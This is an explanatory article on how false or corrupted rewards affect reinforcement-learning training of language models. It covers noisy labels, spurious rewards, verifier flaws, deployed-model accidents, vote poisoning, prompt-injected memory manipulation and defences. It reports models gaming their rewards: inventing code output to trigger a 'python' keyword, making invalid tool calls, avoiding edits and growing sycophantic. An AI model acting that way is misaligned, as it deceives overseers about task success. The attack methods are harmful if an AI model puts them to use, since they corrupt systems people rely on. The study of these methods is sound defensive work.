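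Almost all the reward errors were simulated or accidental. Researchers simulated most of them by flipping correct rewards, putting wrong answers in the answer key or building a flaw into the verifier. The accidental ones came from human mistakes in answer keys and weaknesses in checking models. No attacker chose the rewards in any of these training runs, although anyone who controls a model's rewards can also use them to erode its safety training.

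### One update in numbers

Most of the studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. This is a policy-gradient algorithm that compares several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a question, six correct and two wrong. With true rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.75/0.433 = −1.73.

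| Rewards | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All true | 0.58 each | −1.73 each |
| One correct answer rejected | 0.77 for five, −1.29 for the rejected one | −1.29 each |
| All flipped | −0.58 each | 1.73 each |

If one correct answer in a group is falsely rejected, the algorithm treats that answer exactly like a wrong one. The group as a whole still pushes the model in the right direction, about three-quarters as strongly as before. Flipping every reward reverses the push completely.

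If all eight answers to a question get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. True rewards therefore stop changing a model on questions it always answers correctly. If one of the eight correct answers is falsely rejected, the updates resume, with an advantage of −2.65 for that answer and 0.38 for each of the other seven. This mostly moves probability from one correct answer to others.

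### Below the start, below the clean run, or no loss

A model trained on false rewards can end up below its starting score, above that score but below a model trained on correct rewards, or level with that model. It has lost ability only in the first case. Reports of "robust" or "destructive" results often differ mainly in whether they emphasise the comparison with the starting score or with the model trained on correct rewards.

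Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, produced both kinds of loss in one set of experiments. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on 800 mathematics problems after replacing some of the correct answers. One series used replacements that the model was very unlikely to produce, and the other used wrong answers that the model had just given. The table shows the average score on six mathematics tests. The model scored 24.8 before this training.

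| Share of wrong labels | Labels the model is unlikely to produce | Labels matching the model's own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Only the last run ended below the starting score. The others improved the model, but most improved it by 6 to 10 points less than the best run in the table.

If a question's wrong label is an answer the model never gives, the verifier rejects every attempt and the question has no effect on the model. With 90% of the labels corrupted, the remaining 80 problems still taught the model a lot. A wrong label that matches a mistake the model makes is worse, because the verifier then rewards the mistake and rejects the correct answer.

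Mathematics scores also understated the damage. As the share of matching wrong labels rose from 10% to 70%, the mathematics average fell by only 3 points, but the average on three tests of science and general knowledge fell by 10 points, from 56.8 to 46.7.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier's errors are random, so the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Correct answers then earn an average reward equal to the share of them that the verifier accepts, and wrong answers earn an average equal to the share of those that it accepts. The difference between these averages is Youden's index:

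J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

With a perfect verifier the difference is 1, so random errors scale the learning signal by J. If the verifier flips a share f of all rewards, it accepts 1 − f of the correct answers and f of the wrong ones:

J = (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f

Flipping 10% of rewards leaves 80% of the signal, flipping 40% leaves 20%, and flipping half leaves none.

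Verifiers in use seem to have a J well above zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of these, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model checking answers to the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

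### The change at J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this scaling into a theory of how accuracy changes over time. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. Under GRPO, p changes at this rate:

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, including the false ones. The equation follows in three steps:

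1. GRPO divides rewards by σ, so the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ.
2. The algorithm learns by comparing correct and wrong answers, so it needs both. This makes the change in the log-odds of a wrong answer proportional to p(1 − p).
3. Converting a change in log-odds into a change in probability multiplies it by p(1 − p) again.

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls. If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer and accuracy approaches 100%. If J is exactly zero, nothing changes systematically, though the model can still drift by chance. If J is below zero, wrong answers come to dominate and accuracy collapses. Rad and colleagues call the change at zero a phase transition.

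Whether accuracy rises or falls does not depend on the model's starting accuracy, unless the model is always right or always wrong. This resembles the bounds that Zhang and colleagues proved for Q-learning, where prior training affected only how long an attack takes. GRPO may make that time much shorter. If every reward is flipped, J is −1, and solving the equation gives about 20 units of training time for accuracy to fall from 99% to 50%, compared with 108 for the plain policy gradient in the two-action task. GRPO divides the update by σ, which is only about 0.1 when a model is right 99% of the time, so the update is about ten times larger.

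However, the equation assumes very large groups. With eight answers per question, a model that is right 99% of the time gets all eight right in 92% of groups. Flipping all the rewards in such a group changes nothing because the rewards are still equal, so the decline would start more slowly than the equation predicts.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code while simulating errors in the rewards. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

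### Why slower learning can still mean a lower score

According to the theory, random errors with a positive J affect how fast a model learns but not its final performance, provided training continues for long enough. Gupta and Joshi report that in Rad and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with correct rewards scored 20.8. With a verifier at J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

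The equation may explain why false acceptances did more harm at the same J. For a model that is right 20% of the time, J/σ is about 1.3 if all the verifier's errors are false rejections but only 0.7 if they are all false acceptances. For a model that is right 95% of the time, J/σ is 0.7 with false rejections and 2.5 with false acceptances. A policy that is already good should therefore improve more slowly when the verifier rejects correct answers than when it accepts wrong ones, but experiments that begin with a weak model would not show this.

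A KL penalty, which keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, can also change the final score. For a penalty of weight β on plain average rewards, without GRPO's division by σ, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is:

final log-odds of a correct answer = starting log-odds + J/β

With a penalty of β = 0.5, a model that starts at 50% accuracy ends at 88% if its rewards are perfect but at 69% if J is 0.4, however long training lasts. If J is −0.4, a model that starts at 90% falls only to 80%, so its good start protects it permanently. This protection depends on a strong penalty, and with β = 0.05 the same model would fall to 0.3%.

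Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training. Random reward flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The study's unusual training set-up may have caused part of this loss, since restoring a standard limit on update size recovered about 6 points.

### Why Qwen tolerated errors that ruined Llama

The best-known evidence that language models tolerate wrong rewards comes from Lv and colleagues, as reported by Gupta and Joshi. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B, and its MATH-500 score still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with no rewards flipped. When they flipped the rewards for half the questions, the model learned nothing. Both results fit the theory, since J is 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%.

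The starting score of 4.82% probably understates what the model could do. Yang and colleagues' smaller Qwen model scored 52.6% on the same test before any reinforcement learning. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning to finish answers and present them in the expected form, which is easy even with a weak signal.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for only 30% of questions. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. One possible reason is that this model can get worse even when its rewards are correct. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), it reached a coding score of 0.658 with correct rewards but ended the run at 0.505.

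The effect of wrong rewards also depends on a model's earlier training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct labels with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong. Llama models did worse once 50% were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in ordinary training text. Llama models earned almost the same rewards during training whatever the share of wrong labels, which suggests that they were memorising the labels.

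Before applying reinforcement learning to a small Llama model, Rahman and colleagues trained it on 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text, then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. This version improved even with 70% of labels wrong, while the standard instruction-trained version stayed flat or declined. Prior training can therefore protect a model from false rewards, but whether the model has learned to reason its way to an answer matters more than the amount of training.

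### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Plesner and colleagues simulated reward errors while training Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. They inverted every test result for every answer to a random share of the problems, and drew a new random set on each pass through them. The average test score was 0.49 before training and 0.89 after training with correct rewards. Inverting up to 20% of problems lowered the trained score by less than 1 percentage point, inverting 30% lowered it by about 2, and inverting 40% or more lowered it substantially.

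These small losses are uncertain because the study used only 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues do not claim a general threshold below which errors are harmless.

Inverting a whole group is also a mild error. It reverses the update for that question but keeps the comparison between answers intact. If this happens to 20% of questions, the average update still has 60% of its normal strength and points the right way. Flipping 10% of individual answers did more harm, lowering the best score from 0.90 to about 0.86, whereas inverting 10% of whole groups left it at 0.89. Flipping individual answers changes which ones look best within a group, as the false rejection in the worked example did. Each kind of individual flip had only two runs, so the size of the difference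 is uncertain.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached the opposite conclusion. They examined supposedly wrong labels that earlier researchers had used to show that models can learn from incorrect answers. In a sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checker didn't recognise a correct answer written in a different form. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the labels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems, whose labels were all wrong. The model scored 8% to 10% below the clean run on three groups of mathematics tests.

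Even so, its accuracy on a single attempt did not fall below the starting level. But when the model could make several attempts at each problem, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than before training, which suggests that it no longer used some correct approaches.

Zhu and Kang also measured the effect of accidental errors. They found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. Five models trained on the original examples scored between 5.7% and 12.1% lower than the same models trained on corrected ones.

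The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they corrupted rewards differently. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, a question that gave false rewards in one pass through the data would probably give true ones in the next. In Zhu and Kang's, the same wrong answer earned a reward every time. The model had produced these wrong answers itself, so it found them easily. It earned about two and a half times as much reward from the wrong labels as a model trained on correct labels earned from the correct ones.

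Calculating J separately for each question shows why this matters. When a question's label is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer. If 40% of the model's wrong answers match that label, J for the question is −0.4. If half the questions have such labels and the rest are graded perfectly, the average J is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the model should still improve. At 90% wrong labels, the average is 0.1 − 0.36 = −0.26, and the model should get worse. This is only a rough guide, because questions differ in σ, but it matches the pattern in Yang and colleagues' table. If no answers match the wrong labels, J for those questions is zero and the average stays positive.

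Random labels did the most damage in Zhu and Kang's tests. When they replaced every label with a random whole number, the model ended between 6.7% and 27.8% below its starting accuracy. Labels that the model was unlikely to produce had been much less harmful in Yang and colleagues' experiment, but at least 10% of the labels there were still correct. A random number also occasionally matches one of the model's answers. If it matches one answer in a group of 16, that answer's advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces it very strongly.

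### Why random rewards sometimes raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from true ones. J is zero when rewards are completely random, so the model should not have improved. Other model families, including Llama and OLMo, often gained nothing.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a standard feature of GRPO that stops an update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can be pushed down only to 0.72, but the limit never blocks an upward push because even a rise to 1 is an increase of only 11%. For a token with a probability of 0.1, the limit applies in both directions, stopping pushes at 0.08 and 0.12. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally on average,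 but clipping blocks more of the downward pushes on tokens that are already likely, which strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

Qwen2.5-Math often writes out its reasoning as Python code without running it. Training with false rewards raised the share of answers that did this from 65% to more than 90%, and these answers tended to be more accurate. If this explanation is right, the rewards taught the model nothing about mathematics and only made it use an existing ability more often. A model whose common habits are less useful would gain little or get worse.

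Data contamination is another possible explanation. If the model saw the test problems during earlier training, random rewards might strengthen its memory of the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newly generated test that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

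Contamination makes the size of the gain hard to trust, but it does not rule out clipping as part of the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes experiments in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes made reasoning worse. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain from reinforcement learning should at least beat the score the original model gets with a better prompt. Part of the apparent improvement could come from a low starting score. These problems make the result poor evidence that trained models can safely ignore false rewards.

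### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Random errors in the reward give a model nothing to exploit. A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as a word or a format, and the model can learn to produce that feature. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to collect rewards through a flaw without doing the intended task.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues built such flaws into a verifier for arithmetic problems like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The models began with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. In one test, the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "python". Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% for that test, compared with 85.6% in the clean run, so the model lost nearly all the ability it started with.

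The model learned to write Python-like code and then invent the output, rather than just adding the rewarded word to otherwise normal answers. For the problem above, one such answer gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of an otherwise ordinary solution, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

At the start, J would have shown little sign of the problem. Suppose "python" appears in 5% of wrong answers. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, so J is 0.95, higher than for the rule-based checker on MATH-500. But an honest attempt is right only 20% of the time and earns 0.2 on average, while an answer with the keyword always earns 1. As the model learns to use the keyword, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts rises towards 100% and J falls towards zero. By then the model has replaced its calculations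 with invented results, and further training doesn't restore the calculations because every answer earns the same reward.

The theory does not predict this collapse because it treats all wrong answers alike. J never becomes negative here, but wrong answers with the keyword receive as much reward as correct ones and far more than other wrong answers, so they can become more common at the expense of all other answers.

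Egashira and colleagues found that the result depends largely on how often the model shows the rewarded behaviour at the start and whether answers with that behaviour are usually better or worse than its other answers. They measured the second factor by the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give those answers. When the behaviour was common at the start, it led to collapse if it went with wrong answers and to a plateau if it went with correct ones. Rare behaviour that went with wrong answers usually disappeared before the model could exploit it.

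Other tests show directly that the error rate is a poor guide:

- A verifier that rejected every answer in English began by rejecting nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, only later than usual.
- A verifier that accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, above or below, caused a plateau. When it accepted only those on one side, it made fewer errors at first, but the results were worse, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

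Similar failures occur without a deliberately planted flaw. When Plesner and colleagues used a small language model as the verifier, its rewards kept rising while the coding model's true score fell from a peak of 0.704 to 0.652. The researchers did only one such run and did not identify what the coding model had exploited. Gupta and Joshi describe a clearer case, in which a judge tended to approve any answer that opened as if reasoning would follow. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

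A model's initial behavior can determine whether it improves or collapses during training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied a verifier that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. The average reward depends only on the share of answers it accepts. Suppose it accepts 60% of a model's answers and half of those are wrong, so 30% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 90% but four-fifths of the accepted answers are wrong, only 18% of all answers are correct. The average reward has risen by half, while accuracy has fallen by 40%.

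Moya and colleagues first trained a small language model on a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers that the verifier would accept, and answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. In a simpler simulated task, they varied the starting mixture. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, accuracy improved. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

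A policy that is already good at its task may therefore be harder to corrupt in this way. In the arithmetic example, the keyword initially earned five times as much as an honest attempt. For a model that is right 90% of the time, an honest attempt earns 0.9 on average and the keyword earns 1, so the model gains much less by switching. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that models most readily learn to tamper with their verifier when honest rewards are scarce. But even at 90% accuracy the keyword earns slightly more, so high initial accuracy may only delay the collapse. Egashira and colleagues' models all began with low accuracy, and nobody appears to have repeated the keyword test on a model that had already mastered the arithmetic.

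## Can false feedback change a system already in use?

Nobody depended on the language models in those verifier experiments, but some companies keep training models that people already use, with rewards based on how those people respond. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described such a system in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. It trains Composer, the model in the programming tool Cursor. They collect billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current model, convert the users' reactions into rewards, update the model, and release the new version if it does well on a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours, so a faulty reward could affect users on the same day.

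Two accidental faults have already changed Composer's behaviour. In one, the developers initially discarded every example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never produced a negative reward. An attacker who dropped the same rewards would have had the same effect. The developers now count invalid calls as failures.

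The other fault arose because part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

### Two accidents with ChatGPT's rewards

The best-known accident of this kind is an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

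OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

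This can happen even if every vote is sincere. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the reward from users' votes gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the votes count for 20% of the total, the candid answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. If they count for 40%, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the votes count for more than one-third of the total.

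The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because OpenAI's trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes among their measures, and a model trained to win approval is likely to do well on those votes.

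The release began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached all users the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode is good evidence that a change in rewards can quickly alter a capable model in use. We can learn little from it about attackers, because OpenAI added the signal and chose its weight, and did not mention dishonest votes in its account. An attacker could have changed the votes but not their weight. The episode also doesn't isolate the effect of the votes, because the same update changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI says only that each change may have contributed.

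A more trivial fault lasted much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward used to train it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, making them nearly 80 times as common in its responses as in others.

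The error in the reward was small but consistent, and the habit it produced also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers with it. Some of the models' own answers went into the examples for later training, which probably reinforced the habit. OpenAI eventually removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4.

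### How one wrong sign made GPT-2 fluent and offensive

An accident in 2019 shows what can happen when the whole reward is reversed. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. People picked the best of four continuations, and a separate network, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices. GPT-2 then trained on this reward:

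R = r − β × log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training gives it, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives it. The second part is the KL penalty, with strength β. It lowers the reward for text that has become much more probable than it was in the original model, which keeps the output close to natural language.

While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues do not print the faulty formula. They do report that training still kept the model close to natural language, so the two reversals must have cancelled out for the penalty:

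faulty R = −[r + β × log(π/ρ)] = −r − β × log(π/ρ)

The best policy under this formula writes the text that people would rate worst, as long as it still reads naturally. The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

An example with invented numbers shows why the model did not write gibberish instead. The policy that maximises the faulty reward gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ × e^(−r/β). Suppose β is 0.25 and the original model writes neutral text, which scores 0, and three other kinds of text.

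| Text | Score r | Share before training | Share after training on the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 1 | 90% | 0.01% |
| Explicit | −3 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Gibberish | −3 | One in a billion | One in a million |

Explicit text and gibberish have the same score, so the faulty reward favours them equally. But explicit text was initially a million times more common, and the KL penalty preserves that ratio. If the penalty had become a bonus, rare text would have received extra reward, and gibberish would have become more common than explicit text.

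A much stronger penalty of β = 3 would have kept explicit text below 1%, but training on correct rewards would then have raised the share of pleasant text only from 90% to 93%.

The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests a mechanism that would let any rater halt training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line. The bug was an accident in a research project rather than a public product, but an attacker with access to the training code could get the same result by changing two signs.

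### What a few hundred votes can change

Ordinary users cannot edit the training code, but they can vote on a model's answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether votes alone could make a language model repeat false claims. Their attacker chooses the prompts and votes on the answers but cannot write the answers. The prompts lead the model to give the false answer some of the time, and the attacker votes for it when it appears. The attacker could not vote for a false answer that never appeared, and votes would have little left to change if it always appeared.

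In their main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 200 poisoned votes mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. The training method, KTO, makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. It needs no separate reward model, so the votes act as rewards. The researchers then tested the model without the attacker's prompts.

| What the attacker promoted | Multiple choice before | Multiple choice after | Open-ended answers after |
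|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about an invented animal | 5% | 51% to 65% | Mostly unchanged |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Mostly unchanged |
| Insecure code | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

Scores on a general knowledge test barely moved, so a routine check of the model's abilities would have missed the attack.

For the false news, 100 poisoned votes were enough for a statistically significant effect. The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share of the total. When the researchers added 10,000 ordinary votes to the 100 poisoned ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary votes did little to counter the attack because they concerned other subjects. In a bandit task, by contrast, every correct reward for an arm makes that arm's average harder to shift. Honest votes on the same question might protect a language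 model in a similar way, but the researchers did not test this.

Multiple-choice questions make the attack look stronger than it would be in ordinary conversation. When the model wrote its own answers, it kept its original ones about the animal and the news even with 2,000 poisoned votes out of 5,000. With 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The attack promoted insecure code much more easily. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can shift a model between behaviours it has already learned more easily than they can replace its knowledge. If so, earlier training would protect some behaviours much better than others.

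The attack's effect also depends on the training method. The researchers repeated the attack on the invented animal using DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, and found an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They call these effects comparable to the earlier ones, but the multiple-choice effect is much smaller than before.

The experiments simulate a company that trains on votes without screening them. A real company might limit how much one account can contribute or look for many votes on an unusual subject. Hillel and colleagues could not test such safeguards. A popular chatbot might also collect millions of votes, whereas the most diluted attack they describe had one poisoned vote for every 100 ordinary ones. The study therefore shows a possible way to attack a deployed model, but not that it would work on any particular product.

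Many developers, like Ziegler and colleagues, train a reward model on people's choices. False choices can then affect rewards on subjects that the attacker never touched. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area reversed its preferences in seven other areas. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model from which the reward model was built. A policy trained on those reversed preferences would be in much the same position as GPT-2 trained with the wrong reward sign.

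### False rewards in the input of a fixed model

All the cases so far involve changes to a model's parameters. False rewards can also mislead a fixed policy if it takes past rewards as input. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* tests this on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The researchers first train it on many tasks to predict the best action from a record of earlier states, actions and rewards. In a new task, the record starts empty, and the transformer's choices improve as each step adds to it.

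In the main test, the transformer makes 500 choices among five arms, each with an average reward between 0 and 1. The attacker can alter 40% of the rewards. If it targets only one arm, it can subtract about 3 points from each reward it alters, which lowers that arm's average by about 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points, more than the largest possible gap between two arms. The table shows the regret, or the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

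| Learner | Correct rewards | Random changes | Attack designed for that learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Transformer with adversarial training | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| UCB adapted for corrupted rewards | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

Thompson sampling is a standard algorithm that chooses each arm with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. It did better than the transformer when rewards were correct but much worse under attack.

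In adversarial training, the researchers train the transformer alongside attackers that learn to lower its true reward. The transformer learns to predict the best action from the poisoned record. This defence cut the regret under attack from 59.4 to 24.2 and added little regret when the rewards were correct. It probably works because the transformer learns which rewards are plausible. In these tasks a reward of −2 is almost certainly false, but ordinary UCB would still average it in. The defence gave no protection against random changes to the rewards, which were not part of its training.

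Training the transformer against simpler attackers also gave little protection against an attacker who adapted to its past choices. Its regret was 88.1, compared with 97.9 for an undefended transformer, and results varied widely between runs. Training against adaptive attackers reduced regret under this attack to 37.1, but regret with correct rewards was then 21.3.

The researchers also tested a small grid with two goals, one worth 1 point and the other 2. An attack cut the undefended transformer's total reward from 307 to 144. With adversarial training, it earned 242 under attack but only 267 with correct rewards. A policy-gradient learner that had practised for 100 episodes was almost as robust, earning 229 under attack and 242 without.

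Adversarial training also requires knowing the best action for every training task, which may not be possible in practice. When the researchers replaced 30% of these actions with the second-best choice, regret under attack in the five-arm task rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

Removing the false rewards from the record undoes the damage without retraining, because the transformer's parameters never changed. Each test began with an empty record, so the transformer had no information about its current task when the attack started. Imitating an attack on a trained policy would require filling the record with correct rewards first, which this study did not do.

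### Attacks outside the laboratory

Searches of news coverage from 2025 and 2026 turned up no confirmed attack on the rewards of a deployed system. Attackers have instead interfered with what such systems read and remember, without needing to change any reward. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found 50 different prompts designed to make AI assistants remember particular companies or websites as trustworthy. The prompts came from 31 organisations, and some were hidden behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) records that a coordinated campaign on Reddit led a search assistant to report falsely that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies.

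The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried to poison a deployed model's rewards. Companies rarely publish the votes they train on, and a successful attack might look like an unexplained quirk. OpenAI first investigated the goblins after launching GPT-5.1 but did not connect them to the Nerdy personality until after GPT-5.4, even though it had full access to its rewards and training data.

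## What protects rewards in each phase, and can damage be repaired?

An attacker can alter a reward wherever a system produces, sends, stores or calculates it. Those places change as the system moves from data collection to initial training, fine-tuning and learning after release, so no single safeguard covers every phase. Most safeguards also depend on something the attacker cannot reach, such as a clean copy of the policy or a trustworthy second check on its answers.

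### Data collection: securing the source and the timing

Many rewards exist before training begins, in recordings, users' votes or answer keys. Someone with access to the database that stores them can change them, and a dishonest voter can supply false ones.

To protect rewards from tampering, their source can digitally sign each one together with the state, action and step number. The signature exposes any change to the reward's value, and the step number ties a late reward to the right action. The time stamps in the Atari experiments checked the order of rewards but did not match late ones to their actions. Signing adds little overhead in a database, but a robot that calculates rewards on a shared processor may need separate secure hardware.

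The learner also needs a rule for handling steps whose rewards were dropped. Skipping those steps is risky, as Cursor's discarded tool calls showed. It is safer to pause training until someone has explained why the rewards are missing.

A signature does not show that the reward was correct when it was signed. A dishonest vote or a reward from faulty code can still carry a valid signature. People can recheck a sample of the data, but this is slow.

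### First training: filters and guarantees

Once training starts, an attacker may also reach the link between the environment and the learner, or the learner's stored experience. The easiest defence is to clip every reward to its valid range, so that one very large false reward cannot overturn a policy. Zhang and colleagues' safety threshold implies that wide margins between good and bad actions also help. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* combines clipping with a statistical filter for unusual rewards, and reports that this maintained the wireless network's performance under attack.

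Clipping does not correct sign flips that stay within the valid range, and an outlier filter can remove the rewards that matter most. Suppose one reward in 100 is 1 or −1, as when a player wins or loses a point in Pong, and the rest are 0. The standard deviation is about 0.1, so a filter that rejects anything more than three standard deviations from the average discards every point won or lost.

Other defences have guarantees, but only against particular kinds of attacker. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker wants one specific policy and changes the rewards as little as possible to make it better than every alternative by some margin. Such minimal changes leave a recognisable pattern, because the actions that the attacker had to make look worse end up exactly that margin below the target.

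In the same two-action task, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. If the attacker wants B to look better by 0.1, the smallest change lowers A to 0.45 and raises B to 0.55. A learner that trusts these rewards picks B and earns 0. The defender sees a gap of exactly 0.1 and concludes that the attacker may have moved some amount x from A to B. The true rewards could be 0.45 + x and 0.55 − x, for any x of zero or more. A policy that picks A less than half the time could do arbitrarily badly if x is large. Of the remaining policies, picking each action half the time has the highest worst-case reward, 0.5. It also earns 0.5 under the actual rewards of 1 and 0.

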